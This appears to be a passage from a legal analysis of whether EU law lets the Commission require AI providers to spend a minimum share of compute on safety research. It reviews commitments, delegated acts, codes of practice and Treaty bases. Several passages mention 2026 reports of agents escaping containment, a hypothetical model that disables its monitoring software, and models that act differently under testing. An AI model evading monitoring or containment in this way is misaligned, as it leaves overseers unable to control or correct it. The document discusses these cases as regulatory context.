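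In competition law, however, the Commission first sets out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, which gives a court something to compare the commitment with. Article 93(3) of the AI Act requires only that the provider make its offer during the dialogue. Competition law also requires the Commission to publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments, which the AI Act does not. That could matter to customers who depend on the provider's chips, since the 10 units might come from the compute that serves them. A court might therefore expect the Commission to write down its concerns and consult those affected before it relied on *Alrosa*.

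Commitments are also harder to enforce than in competition cases, where the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list such a breach as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to argue that the commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, or prove a different infringement. It can, however, reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the measures prove ineffective, which gives the provider some reason to offer more than the minimum.

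Legal scholars have criticised *Alrosa* for assuming that commitments are voluntary. *Best and even better practices in commitment procedures after Alrosa*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, contrasts the Court of Justice's view with that of the General Court, which wanted nearly full review because a Commission decision is what makes commitments binding. Cengiz (2011) argues that the Court of Justice's lenient standard gives companies too little protection against misuse of the Commission's powers. Cavicchi likewise thinks the remaining restraint on the Commission comes more from the Commission itself than from the courts. The criticism applies with some force to AI, because a company negotiating over its research budget knows that the Commission can withdraw its model from the market.

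Under Article 93(3), even a willing provider can commit only to mitigation measures that address a systemic risk at EU level. Spending ten units on oversight research would qualify. Most of the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed would not, although the company could still promise the full share publicly.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far used only the first of these powers against a provider. Foo reported that it was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents on 31 July 2026, two days before its powers began. In August it sent its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen did not say which companies received them.

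Requests about the escapes followed in October. Constantin reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Scientific Panel also contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

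The last question comes closest to research. If the answers show that monitoring is getting worse and nobody knows how to restore it, the Commission will have an initial case for an evaluation, and perhaps for a request like the one to the hypothetical provider.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc, the proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and people familiar with the matter said the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only its requests for information. It has not announced an evaluation, a request for measures or a commitment in either case.

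Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission opens formal proceedings with a view to a possible fine. They would not by themselves lead to a research order, and could end in a large fine with no new research. Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can also evaluate a model or request measures without opening proceedings, so an evaluation could lead to new research without a fine.

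Besides their arguments about the Act's research exclusions, OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the July disclosures concerned events before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. EU law does not allow retroactive penalties, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment continued after that date. A request for mitigation would not face this objection, because it concerns the risk that a model poses now.

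Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The campaigners also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their compute. Without this, the Commission would struggle to tell whether a company had kept a promise of 10 units.

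### Why separate orders do not add up to a floor

The Commission might try to create an industry-wide minimum by sending the same request to every provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to evaluate each company's models first, and the results would differ. One model might disable its monitoring software, another might help users design a pathogen, and a third might show no serious fault. Requests based on those findings would differ in the type and amount of research they required, and the third provider would receive no request. If the Commission asked all three to spend 20 percent on safety research, each could reply that the figure was not based on the evaluation of its own model.

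Parallel commitments from several providers could come closer to a common minimum, since providers may promise more than the Commission could order. But a company facing no serious concern has little reason to accept a cost that its competitors might refuse, and the Commission cannot hold one company to another's promise. A provider that entered the market later would not be bound by any minimum.

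## What the Commission could add through delegated and implementing acts

Requiring every provider to spend a minimum share on safety research would need a general rule. The Commission can make general rules without a new law, through delegated and implementing acts, but only where the AI Act gives it the power. None of those powers covers a minimum share. The closest the Commission could come is requiring providers to record how much compute they use to make a model safe, and even that requirement would have legal weaknesses.

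### Who can block each kind of act

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law may allow the Commission to adopt delegated acts that supplement or amend the law's non-essential elements, as long as the law defines the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Supplementing a law means working out details that the legislature left open, while amending it means changing its text.

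Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and then notify both institutions. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

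Article 290 reserves essential elements for the legislature because of how delegated acts are adopted. A law passes only if both Parliament and the Council approve it, whereas a delegated act passes unless a majority in either one objects. If the Commission could settle major questions by delegated act, it could introduce rules that could not have passed as law.

Under Article 291, an EU law can empower the Commission to adopt implementing acts where the law needs uniform conditions for its application. These acts may add detail, but they may not change the law or add new elements to it. National governments supervise the Commission's use of these powers through a committee of their representatives. In the examination procedure, which applies to most of the implementing acts that matter here, a qualified majority of the committee can block a draft, although the Commission may refer it to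 an appeal committee. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it cannot veto it.

### Why a minimum share is an essential element

The leading case on the boundary concerns border patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, required guards to watch the sea borders and apprehend people who crossed them illegally. The Code allowed additional measures to supplement its non-essential elements. On that basis, the Council adopted rules for patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules allowed guards to stop, board and seize ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament had not used its right to oppose the rules but challenged them in court.

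In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), the Court of Justice held that only the legislature could adopt such rules, for two reasons. First, adopting them required weighing conflicting interests, and the guards' powers would vary greatly with the outcome. The use of force, for instance, could be compulsory, optional or forbidden. Second, the powers interfered with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved.

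The Court of Justice held that judges must use objective grounds to decide which elements of a law are essential, taking account of the field concerned. It rejected the Council's argument that the legislature could decide this for itself. Parliament could sue even though it had not opposed the rules.

A safety share would almost certainly fail the first part of this test, because whoever set it would have to weigh the benefit of more safety research against slower capability research, worse service for customers and the cost to companies. The wide range of the public proposals suggests how much the outcome depends on who does the weighing.

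The Commission could reply that the legislature made the political choice in Article 55, by requiring providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that a percentage only fills in the detail. Its similar argument about the border rules failed because the Code required guards to apprehend people but had no rules on what the guards could do to those people. Article 55 likewise requires mitigation but has no rules on how a company divides its resources.

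A provider has a weaker argument based on fundamental rights. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky note in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* that the border case combined a question about the EU institutions with the interception of migrants at sea. Moving 12 units of compute from one research team to another affects a company's freedom to conduct its business, but it is hardly comparable to detaining someone on a ship. A floor of 1 or 2 percent might not interfere with that freedom enough to require a decision by the legislature on this ground alone, though it would still be a political choice.

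"Political choice" is a vague standard, since almost any number in a regulation involves one. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, but the legislature chose the first number and required that any new one keep the threshold reflecting the state of the art. The legislature has provided neither a number nor a criterion for a minimum share of spending on safety research.

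### Four powers over general-purpose models

Even if a court interpreted "essential elements" loosely, the Commission would still need a specific power. The powers listed in *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* of the amended Act include four that concern general-purpose models. These four run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

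| Power | What the Commission can change | Would a safety share fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 51(3) | The threshold of 10^25 operations, and the benchmarks and indicators used to identify the most capable models | No. It affects which providers carry the systemic-risk duties, but adds no duty |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as one with systemic risk | No. The criteria concern a model's capabilities and reach |
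| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what providers document under Annex XI, especially training compute and energy use | Only a method of counting |
| Article 53(6) | The contents of the technical documentation (Annex XI) and of the information for firms that build on the model (Annex XII) | Possibly a record of safety compute, but no minimum |

None of the four lets the Commission add to the duties in Article 55. If it lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, more companies would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, some would probably leave the tier. In either case, a company would have to change its research budget only as far as its own risks required.

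Making a low safety share one of the Annex XIII criteria for designation would bring few of the most important developers into the systemic-risk tier, because the developers of the most capable models are in it already. The new criterion would also fit poorly with the existing ones, which include a model's number of parameters, its training compute and its number of users. These all help to show what the model can do or how far its effects could spread, whereas a company's research budget shows neither.

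The Digital Omnibus added two delegated powers in July 2026, but neither concerns general-purpose models. The first, in Article 2(13), covers overlaps between the AI Act and product laws. According to Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The second, in Article 30(2), concerns the procedure for notifying the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems.

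### Recording safety compute under Annex XI

The remaining power is in Article 53(6), which lets the Commission amend Annex XI, the list of what a provider's technical documentation must contain, "in light of evolving technological developments". Every provider must describe the model's design, training data, training compute and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they evaluated the model and, where applicable, how they attacked it to find weaknesses and how they adapted it, including through alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends).

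The Commission could try to add the compute spent on safety to this list. The new item would fit with the existing ones, since a provider that already documents its training compute and its safety tests would only have to state how much compute the tests used. It also wouldn't dictate how the provider spends its budget, so it would be much easier to defend as non-essential than a minimum share.

Technology has arguably created a need for compute records. As AI agents take over research, a record of compute shows more about a developer's effort than a list of staff and methods does.

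The case against starts from Article 53(1)(a), which requires technical documentation "of the model", whereas a safety share describes a company. Suppose that 3 of the invented provider's 8 safety units went into testing and correcting its new model, while 5 went into general research on how models work. The 3 units are part of that model's development. The other 5 aren't tied to any particular model, and the 92 units of capability research include work on products that may never be released. The Commission can add to Annex XI, but it can't make the annex cover the whole company unless Article 53(1)(a) also changes, and only the legislature can amend that article.

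The condition about technology is a second obstacle, because the Commission would have to show that a change in the technology had made the present documentation inadequate. It could not rely on growing public concern. People who want to see safety budgets mostly worry about developers' priorities, and a company that neglects safety to release a model sooner is responding to competition rather than to a change in the technology.

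A record limited to the model therefore looks lawful, but a record of the company's overall share looks doubtful. The limited record would still be informative. If the invented provider used 30 units to train the model and 3 to test and correct it, the AI Office could compare that ratio of one to ten with the ratio for a competitor's model. The comparison would be meaningful only if both companies counted in the same way. Article 53(5) would help because it allows the Commission to lay down calculation methods for Annex XI, "in particular" for training compute and energy use, which suggests that the Commission could set methods for other items too. It could specify how to convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and whether a test that also improves the model's capabilities counts as safety work.

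Enforcement would be fairly simple. The Commission could use Article 93(1)(a) to tell a provider to keep the record, and it would not have to evaluate the model first. A provider that kept no record could also be fined. The open-source exemption would not apply, because it excludes models with systemic risk.

However, the public would learn nothing directly. According to *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, providers draw up the documentation so that they can supply it "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities, which must keep it confidential. Article 53 requires providers to publish only the summary of their training content. Amending Annex XI therefore could not create the pressure from customers, investors and politicians that a public disclosure duty depends on.

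The Commission can already request such figures under Article 91 when it needs them to assess compliance. An Annex XI item would add a standard record that exists before any request. That has some value, given that the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their escaped agents were insufficient.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 offers a different route. It lets the Commission adopt implementing acts called common specifications, which are technical specifications that give companies a way to comply with requirements already in the Act. Article 41 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, but *Article 41 Common Specifications*, an online copy of the provision from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that it also covers the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of the chapter on general-purpose models, including those in Article 55 (Section 3).

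The Commission can use this power only as a fallback. It must first ask the European standardisation organisations to draft a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can follow to show compliance. It can proceed if the organisations all refuse, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that does not match the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already published in the EU's Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable period. The European Commission's *Article 41* also requires the Commission to consult the Act's advisory forum and use the examination procedure, so national governments could block the result.

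A common specification could make the duties in Article 55 to evaluate models and mitigate risks much more precise. It might describe how to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, what evidence shows that a monitoring system works, and when a provider needs a research plan because no known method removes a fault. It could also require the plan to name the people and compute assigned to it.

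A provider can meet a company-wide spending percentage and still ignore the one fault that its evaluations have found. A research budget also does not look much like a technical specification, which in EU standardisation law prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system.

Even if the Commission put a 20 percent minimum in a common specification and nobody challenged it, it would not bind providers the way a floor would. A provider that follows a common specification is presumed to comply with the Act, but it may choose another solution if it can justify it as at least equivalent. A company that had dealt with all its systemic risks using 2 units could show the AI Office its results and keep its budget unchanged. The 20 percent minimum would then work as a comply-or-explain rule, and the explanation would be easy for the providers with the least dangerous models.

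If a code of practice fails, the Commission may adopt common rules under Article 56(9). These rules are also implementing acts, so they cannot add a new duty to the Act either.

### A formula in the wrong kind of act

Two judgments of September 2025 show how strictly the EU's courts can treat a formula that determines what companies must pay. Both concern the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms and search engines pay for the Commission's supervision of them. The legislature set the main rules in the DSA itself, requiring each annual fee to be proportionate to the service's average monthly users in the EU and capping each provider's total at 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. The Commission had to set out the detailed method in a delegated act and then fix each company's amount in an implementing act.

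How users are counted therefore makes a large difference to what a platform owes. If supervision costs €60 million and a platform has 100 million of the 1,000 million users counted across all services, it owes €6 million, ignoring the cap. If another method counts 130 million users for that platform and the other services' figures stay the same, it owes about €7.6 million.

The Commission's delegated act of 2023 listed three possible sources for the user numbers, including any other information available to the Commission, but gave no method for calculating them. The Commission then took data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, devised a common method and attached it to the individual decisions. TikTok and Meta challenged the decisions addressed to them.

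In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled TikTok's fee decision, and it annulled Meta's the same day. It accepted that a common method of counting users was reasonable, since the platforms counted them differently and the Commission lacked some of their data. But it held that the method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee and so belonged in the delegated act. By attaching the method to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and deprived Parliament and the Council of their veto.

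The Commission argued that a detailed method would need updating every year and might expose confidential data. The General Court rejected both arguments because the DSA explicitly required a detailed method, and the Commission could not show that an implementing decision protected confidential data any better than a delegated act would. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) stresses that the judges did not decide whether the use of outside data was fair.

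The General Court used "essential" to mean that the fee could not be calculated without the user count, so the count had to go into the delegated act that governs the calculation. The word has a different meaning in Article 290 of the Treaty, under which an essential element may not appear in a delegated act at all.

The Commission has appealed against both judgments. It filed the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists both appeals as pending. Meanwhile, the companies have not got their money back. The General Court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's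 press release on the two cases, *Digital Services Act* (2025). That period has not begun because the appeals are still pending.

Companies are contesting the fees in eleven pending cases, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six of those cases concern the fees for 2025, when all the designated services together paid €54.8 million. A safety share could involve much larger sums. If the invented provider's 100 units of research compute cost €5 billion a year, moving 12 of them to safety would redirect €600 million at that one company, about eleven times the 2025 total for all designated services.

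Under the judgments, the counting method for a safety share must appear in the kind of act the legislature has chosen for it, in enough detail to produce a figure. That method includes the total from which the share is calculated, which can determine whether a provider complies. If a law required the Commission to define that total by delegated act, the Commission could not leave it to guidelines or to an annex to its letters to each provider. The same reasoning applies to the more modest Annex XI record, whose counting rules should go into a delegated act under Article 53(5).

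Even if the Court of Justice dismisses the appeals, another law could let the Commission set a technical method by implementing act, because the General Court relied heavily on the wording of the DSA. The General Court also kept the decisions in effect while the Commission corrected its mistake, and an important reason was that the legislature itself had required the platforms to pay. The AI Act contains no duty to spend a minimum share on safety research. If the Commission created one by itself and a court annulled it, the Commission could not repair it by moving the formula to a different act.

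## What a code of practice could require

The Commission has no power to impose a minimum share of spending on safety research, but a provider can agree to one through a code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for these codes, which providers may sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. The 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to give risk management appropriate resources but sets no percentage. A revised code could include one, but a provider could refuse to sign it and still comply with the Act.

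### How the 2025 code came about

Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice before the final negotiations on the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes instead. The final Act does impose binding duties, but it lets providers help work out how to meet them.

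The AI Office started recruiting participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. It chose 13 unpaid independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Providers also had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly met the experts in large online sessions.

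Unlike the bodies that write European technical standards, the experts did not need a consensus, and they kept some rules that many participants opposed. But the code would have achieved little if no major developer had signed it. One of the experts, Yoshua Bengio, was first author of the 2023 call for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. He chaired the group on technical safeguards, yet the chapter he helped write contains no such figure. The reason may stay unknown for years, because the experts cannot disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

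The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. On 1 August, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments that found the code adequate. The duties for general-purpose models took effect the next day.

Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this and said xAI would have to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

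xAI's choice matters for a safety share because it shows that the Commission lets companies pick chapters. If a revised Safety and Security chapter included a spending minimum, a provider could presumably sign the other two and leave that one out.

### What signatories promise to spend

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Four passages deal directly with the level of resources.

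| Passage | Resources | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recital (e) | Time and resources for assessing and mitigating systemic risk | "Significant investment" |
| Measure 8.2 | Staff, money, information and compute for the people responsible for systemic risk | Appropriate to the risks of the provider's models |
| Commitment 9 | Resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents | Appropriate to the incident's severity and the model's part in it |
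| Appendix 3.4 | Compute, staff, engineering support and time for the teams that evaluate models | Adequate; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations |

Measure 8.2 comes closest to requiring a minimum share of spending on safety. It commits a company's management to oversee the allocation of four kinds of resources, including compute. The chapter's glossary treats such lists as a minimum, so a provider that gave its risk managers staff but no compute would not meet this commitment. The glossary also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory therefore does not commit to spending more than its risks require.

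The measure also covers fewer people than a safety share would. It applies to those the provider has made responsible for systemic risk, such as board committees, a chief risk officer and the managers of research and product teams. A group that studies how models work in general would benefit only if the provider gave it such a responsibility.

Suppose the invented provider had signed the code before its managers turned down the 3-unit plan to find out why its model disables monitoring software. That refusal would be hard to reconcile with Measure 8.2. The AI Office could probably learn of it, since signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the office on request. But, as under Article 55, the provider could correct the problem within its existing safety budget.

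The chapter is weaker on research itself. Recital (f) states that the chapter should encourage providers to "advance the state of the art in AI safety and security", but no commitment requires them to do so. The same recital gives credit to providers that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A spending minimum would discourage this, because a company that got the same result with half the compute would have to spend the savings on other safety work.

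Some commitments will probably lead providers to do research. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. They must also test models in an open-ended way to look for unexpected behaviour. The suggested safety measures include techniques that are still emerging, such as ways to stop a model from subverting its other safeguards, but providers may choose other measures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's standard of risk management far above current industry practice. However, the chapter mostly covers what providers must find out and prevent, not how much they must spend.

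### The indicators that the drafters dropped

A spending percentage would have fitted more easily into the earlier drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had three levels: broad commitments, more specific measures, and key performance indicators to track them. Some of the indicators were quantitative. Article 56(4) of the Act expressly allows codes to contain such indicators "as appropriate", so the share spent on safety research could have been the indicator for a measure on resources.

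In the third draft, the experts dropped the indicators, told participants not to expect them in the final code, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Their drafting principles had never supported a spending minimum. In both drafts, they wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent and that avoided unnecessary proxies. A share of compute is a proxy for safety, and a company can raise it by relabelling capability work.

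The wording on research also changed. Both drafts called for providers to "compete in and advance" the state of the art in safety governance and in methods of collecting evidence. The final text drops the reference to competition and extends the aim to AI safety and security in general. METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a sample company framework that seems to follow the third draft and has separate headings for exploratory research and for sharing tools. The final chapter keeps open-ended testing but has no separate measure on exploratory research or sharing tools.

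### What a signature is worth

The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool. Under Article 55(2), providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. Following such a standard would give them a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission would start by assuming they comply with the duties the standard covers. The code gives no such presumption and states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55.

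A signatory can also break a promise in the code without breaking the Act. If the code set a minimum share of 20 percent and a signatory spent only 15 percent, the Commission could not fine it for the shortfall alone. The Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55, although the shortfall might lead it to look for one.

A provider that does not sign has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". It must work out its own methods without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept. The Commission adds to the pressure to sign in its guidelines, where it promises to trust signatories more and to focus its supervision on whether they keep their commitments, while other providers can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

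These incentives appear to have worked in 2025, but signing required fairly little change from companies that already followed much of the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the code with companies' own safety frameworks, and the versions it lists for Anthropic and OpenAI predate the final code. A spending minimum would add a new cost for any provider that spends less than the minimum.

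### The power that the Omnibus removed

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to extend a code's effect beyond its signatories by approving it through an implementing act and giving it "general validity within the Union". The Commission did not use this power for the 2025 code, and the Act did not explain what "general validity" meant.

On a broad reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. A 20 percent share in the code would then have been close to compulsory. In its answers to companies, the Commission suggested a narrower effect, under which following the approved code would have been one way to show compliance. Even on the broad reading, a provider could have objected that an implementing act cannot add a new duty, whether the Commission writes the duty itself or approves a text by independent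 experts.

The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt implementing acts on codes of practice. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where this is strictly necessary. Codes of practice did not meet that test because they have limited legal effect and, in particular, give no presumption of conformity. The legislature thus confirmed that codes are a modest instrument, which makes it harder to argue that one could impose an obligation as large as a minimum share of spending on safety research.

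Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. It must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously the Board made the assessment jointly with the AI Office, so national governments now advise on codes instead of assessing them.

The amendment left an odd gap. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer contains a procedure with that name for these codes. A company that had not signed might argue that no approved code exists, so it has no need to demonstrate alternatives. But if no code counts as approved, the signatories do not adhere to an approved code either, and everyone has to demonstrate alternatives. Recital 41 points to a more sensible reading, under which providers may rely on any code that the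 Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54 concerns providers' representatives in the EU.)

### Common rules if a code fails

Under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change, the Commission may adopt "common rules" for implementing the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Unlike a code, which providers can choose not to sign, these rules would bind every provider they cover.

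The first condition can no longer be met, because the experts finished the code in time, but the second still can. Article 56(9) attaches its date only to finishing the code. A provider might argue that the date applies to both conditions and that the power has therefore expired, but Article 56(6) requires regular evaluation, which would make little sense if the Commission could not act on a later finding. The reference to the AI Office is not an obstacle, because Article 3(47) makes it a reference to the Commission.

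The Commission would need a valid reason to find the code inadequate. The lack of a minimum safety share would not be one, because the test is whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and neither article requires such a share. The agent escapes of 2026 might be a better reason if they showed that the code's rules on containing models were too weak. The Commission could then replace those rules with stricter ones, but the question would remain whether it could also add a minimum share.

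The reporting deadlines in the code are the best argument that it could require a minimum share for safety research. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets fixed deadlines for this. Signatories must send a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. If common rules could define "undue delay" as more than two days, perhaps they could also define the duty to "mitigate" risks as including a 20 percent minimum share for safety research.

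The comparison with a reporting deadline fails because the deadline makes an existing duty precise, while a minimum share of safety compute would add a second duty. The reporting duty concerns delay, and a provider that reports after two months has delayed. But a provider's share of safety compute does not show whether it has mitigated its risks.

| Possible common rule | Duty it would implement | Within Article 56(9)? |
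| --- | --- | --- |
| Give evaluators enough compute to test a model as thoroughly as a likely attacker would | Evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Yes |
| Keep a staffed research plan while selling a model with a serious fault that no known method removes | Mitigation, Article 55(1)(b) | Probably |
| Record the staff and compute assigned to each systemic risk | Assessment and mitigation, Article 55(1)(b) | Probably |
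| Devote 20 percent of all research compute to safety | None | No |

Article 56(9) also refers back to Article 56(2), which requires measures to be proportionate to the risks. A uniform 20 percent minimum would ignore that requirement. A comply-or-explain rule for providers below 20 percent would be easier to defend, but the Commission would still have to show why 20 percent is a more sensible threshold than 10 or 30.

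### If a revised code demanded 20 percent

Suppose the AI Office arranges a revision of the code, and the new Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to devote 20 percent of their research compute to safety. The Commission assesses the revised code as adequate. The hypothetical provider, which still devotes 8 units out of 100 to safety, declines to sign.

Signing the 2025 version of the code does not commit a provider to later versions. The third draft noted that signatories would need to sign any updates, which follows anyway from the code being voluntary.

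The provider must now demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance with the duties in Article 55(1), so it does not have to offer a substitute for the 12 missing units. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who wrote the 2025 chapter likewise describe it as "a way of complying" with the systemic-risk duties. The provider could follow everything in the revised chapter except the 20 percent share, send the AI Office the same reports that a signatory would, and explain how its 8 units deal with each systemic risk it has found.

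If the AI Office is not convinced, it can use its ordinary powers to question the provider, evaluate its models and act on any serious fault it finds. If the evaluation reveals no serious fault and the provider meets its other duties, it can keep its 8 units.

If most competitors signed the code, the Commission might argue that spending 20 percent had become normal practice and that a non-signatory spending 8 percent needed a convincing explanation. But common practice among signatories cannot create a legal duty for others. Article 55(1)(a) refers to the state of the art for evaluation protocols and tools, not for research budgets.

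Refusing to sign would probably also be much cheaper. With research compute at €5 billion a year, moving 12 units to safety would redirect €600 million. Suppose that refusing would cost the provider €30 million for documenting its own methods and answering extra questions. Signing would then make financial sense only if the provider valued the results of the additional safety research and the other benefits of signing at €570 million a year or more. Even if signing removed all risk of a fine, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion would be redirecting €600 million every year to avoid a fine of at most €600 million.

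Providers might still sign if they wanted to do more safety research but feared that competitors would overtake them while they did it, because a code lets several companies accept the same limit together. However, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers agreements that limit technical development or investment. The companies could argue that each signs separately, under a public process, and that the benefits of safer models justify the restriction. They would want a clear answer from the Commission's competition department before jointly cutting capability research by 13 percent.

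A 20 percent share could also lead some providers to leave the Safety and Security chapter. The EU would then lose their other commitments under it, including outside evaluations and the promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. The drafters could reduce this danger by putting the share in a separate chapter, but the providers that spend the smallest share on safety research would be the most likely to decline to sign it.

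A reporting commitment would be easier to accept. Signatories already have to describe the resources they give their evaluation teams in the reports they send to the AI Office before releasing a model. A revised code could extend this to all safety research and require figures for staff, money and compute, counted in the same way by every signatory. Because the companies would agree to it, the reporting could cover the whole company, which the Commission probably could not require by amending the Act's documentation rules. The invented provider would then have to report its 8 units without having to add another 12.

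## The Treaty basis for a new EU law

Only the European Parliament and the Council could make a safety share binding on every provider, in a separate law or in an amendment to the AI Act. They would most likely rely on Article 114 TFEU, which allows them to adopt laws for the EU's internal market. They could use it only if the safety share prevented trade barriers or unequal competition between member states. So far there is little sign that national rules on safety research would cause either.

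### Amending the AI Act

Only the Commission can formally propose such a law, although Parliament and the Council can ask it to. Parliament then decides by a majority and the Council by a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The process can be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, whereas the original AI Act took more than three years.

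Article 112 requires the Commission to review the AI Act regularly, but none of the scheduled reviews concerns safety research. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Commission must assess by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers. By 2 August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole, with a proposal to amend it where appropriate. One of the 2028 reviews covers energy efficiency in how companies develop general-purpose models, and it mentions binding measures.

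Article 112(10) is more useful to supporters of a safety share. It sets no date and requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", in light of new technology and AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. The agent escapes of 2026 could justify such a proposal. But Article 112 is not a legal basis, because an EU law cannot give the EU legislative powers that the Treaties do not give it.

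In the Omnibus, the legislature has so far distinguished between products and research. It added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. For providers, the ban applies when they place a system on the market or put it into service, and under recital 12 it should not stop them from developing the technical capability. A safety share would go further, because it would regulate how a company develops its models, regardless of what it then sells.

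Besides adding a fifth duty to Article 55(1), Parliament and the Council would therefore have to narrow the exclusion of pre-market research in Article 2(8), set the percentage, define safety research and decide which kind of act should contain the counting method.

### What Article 114 requires

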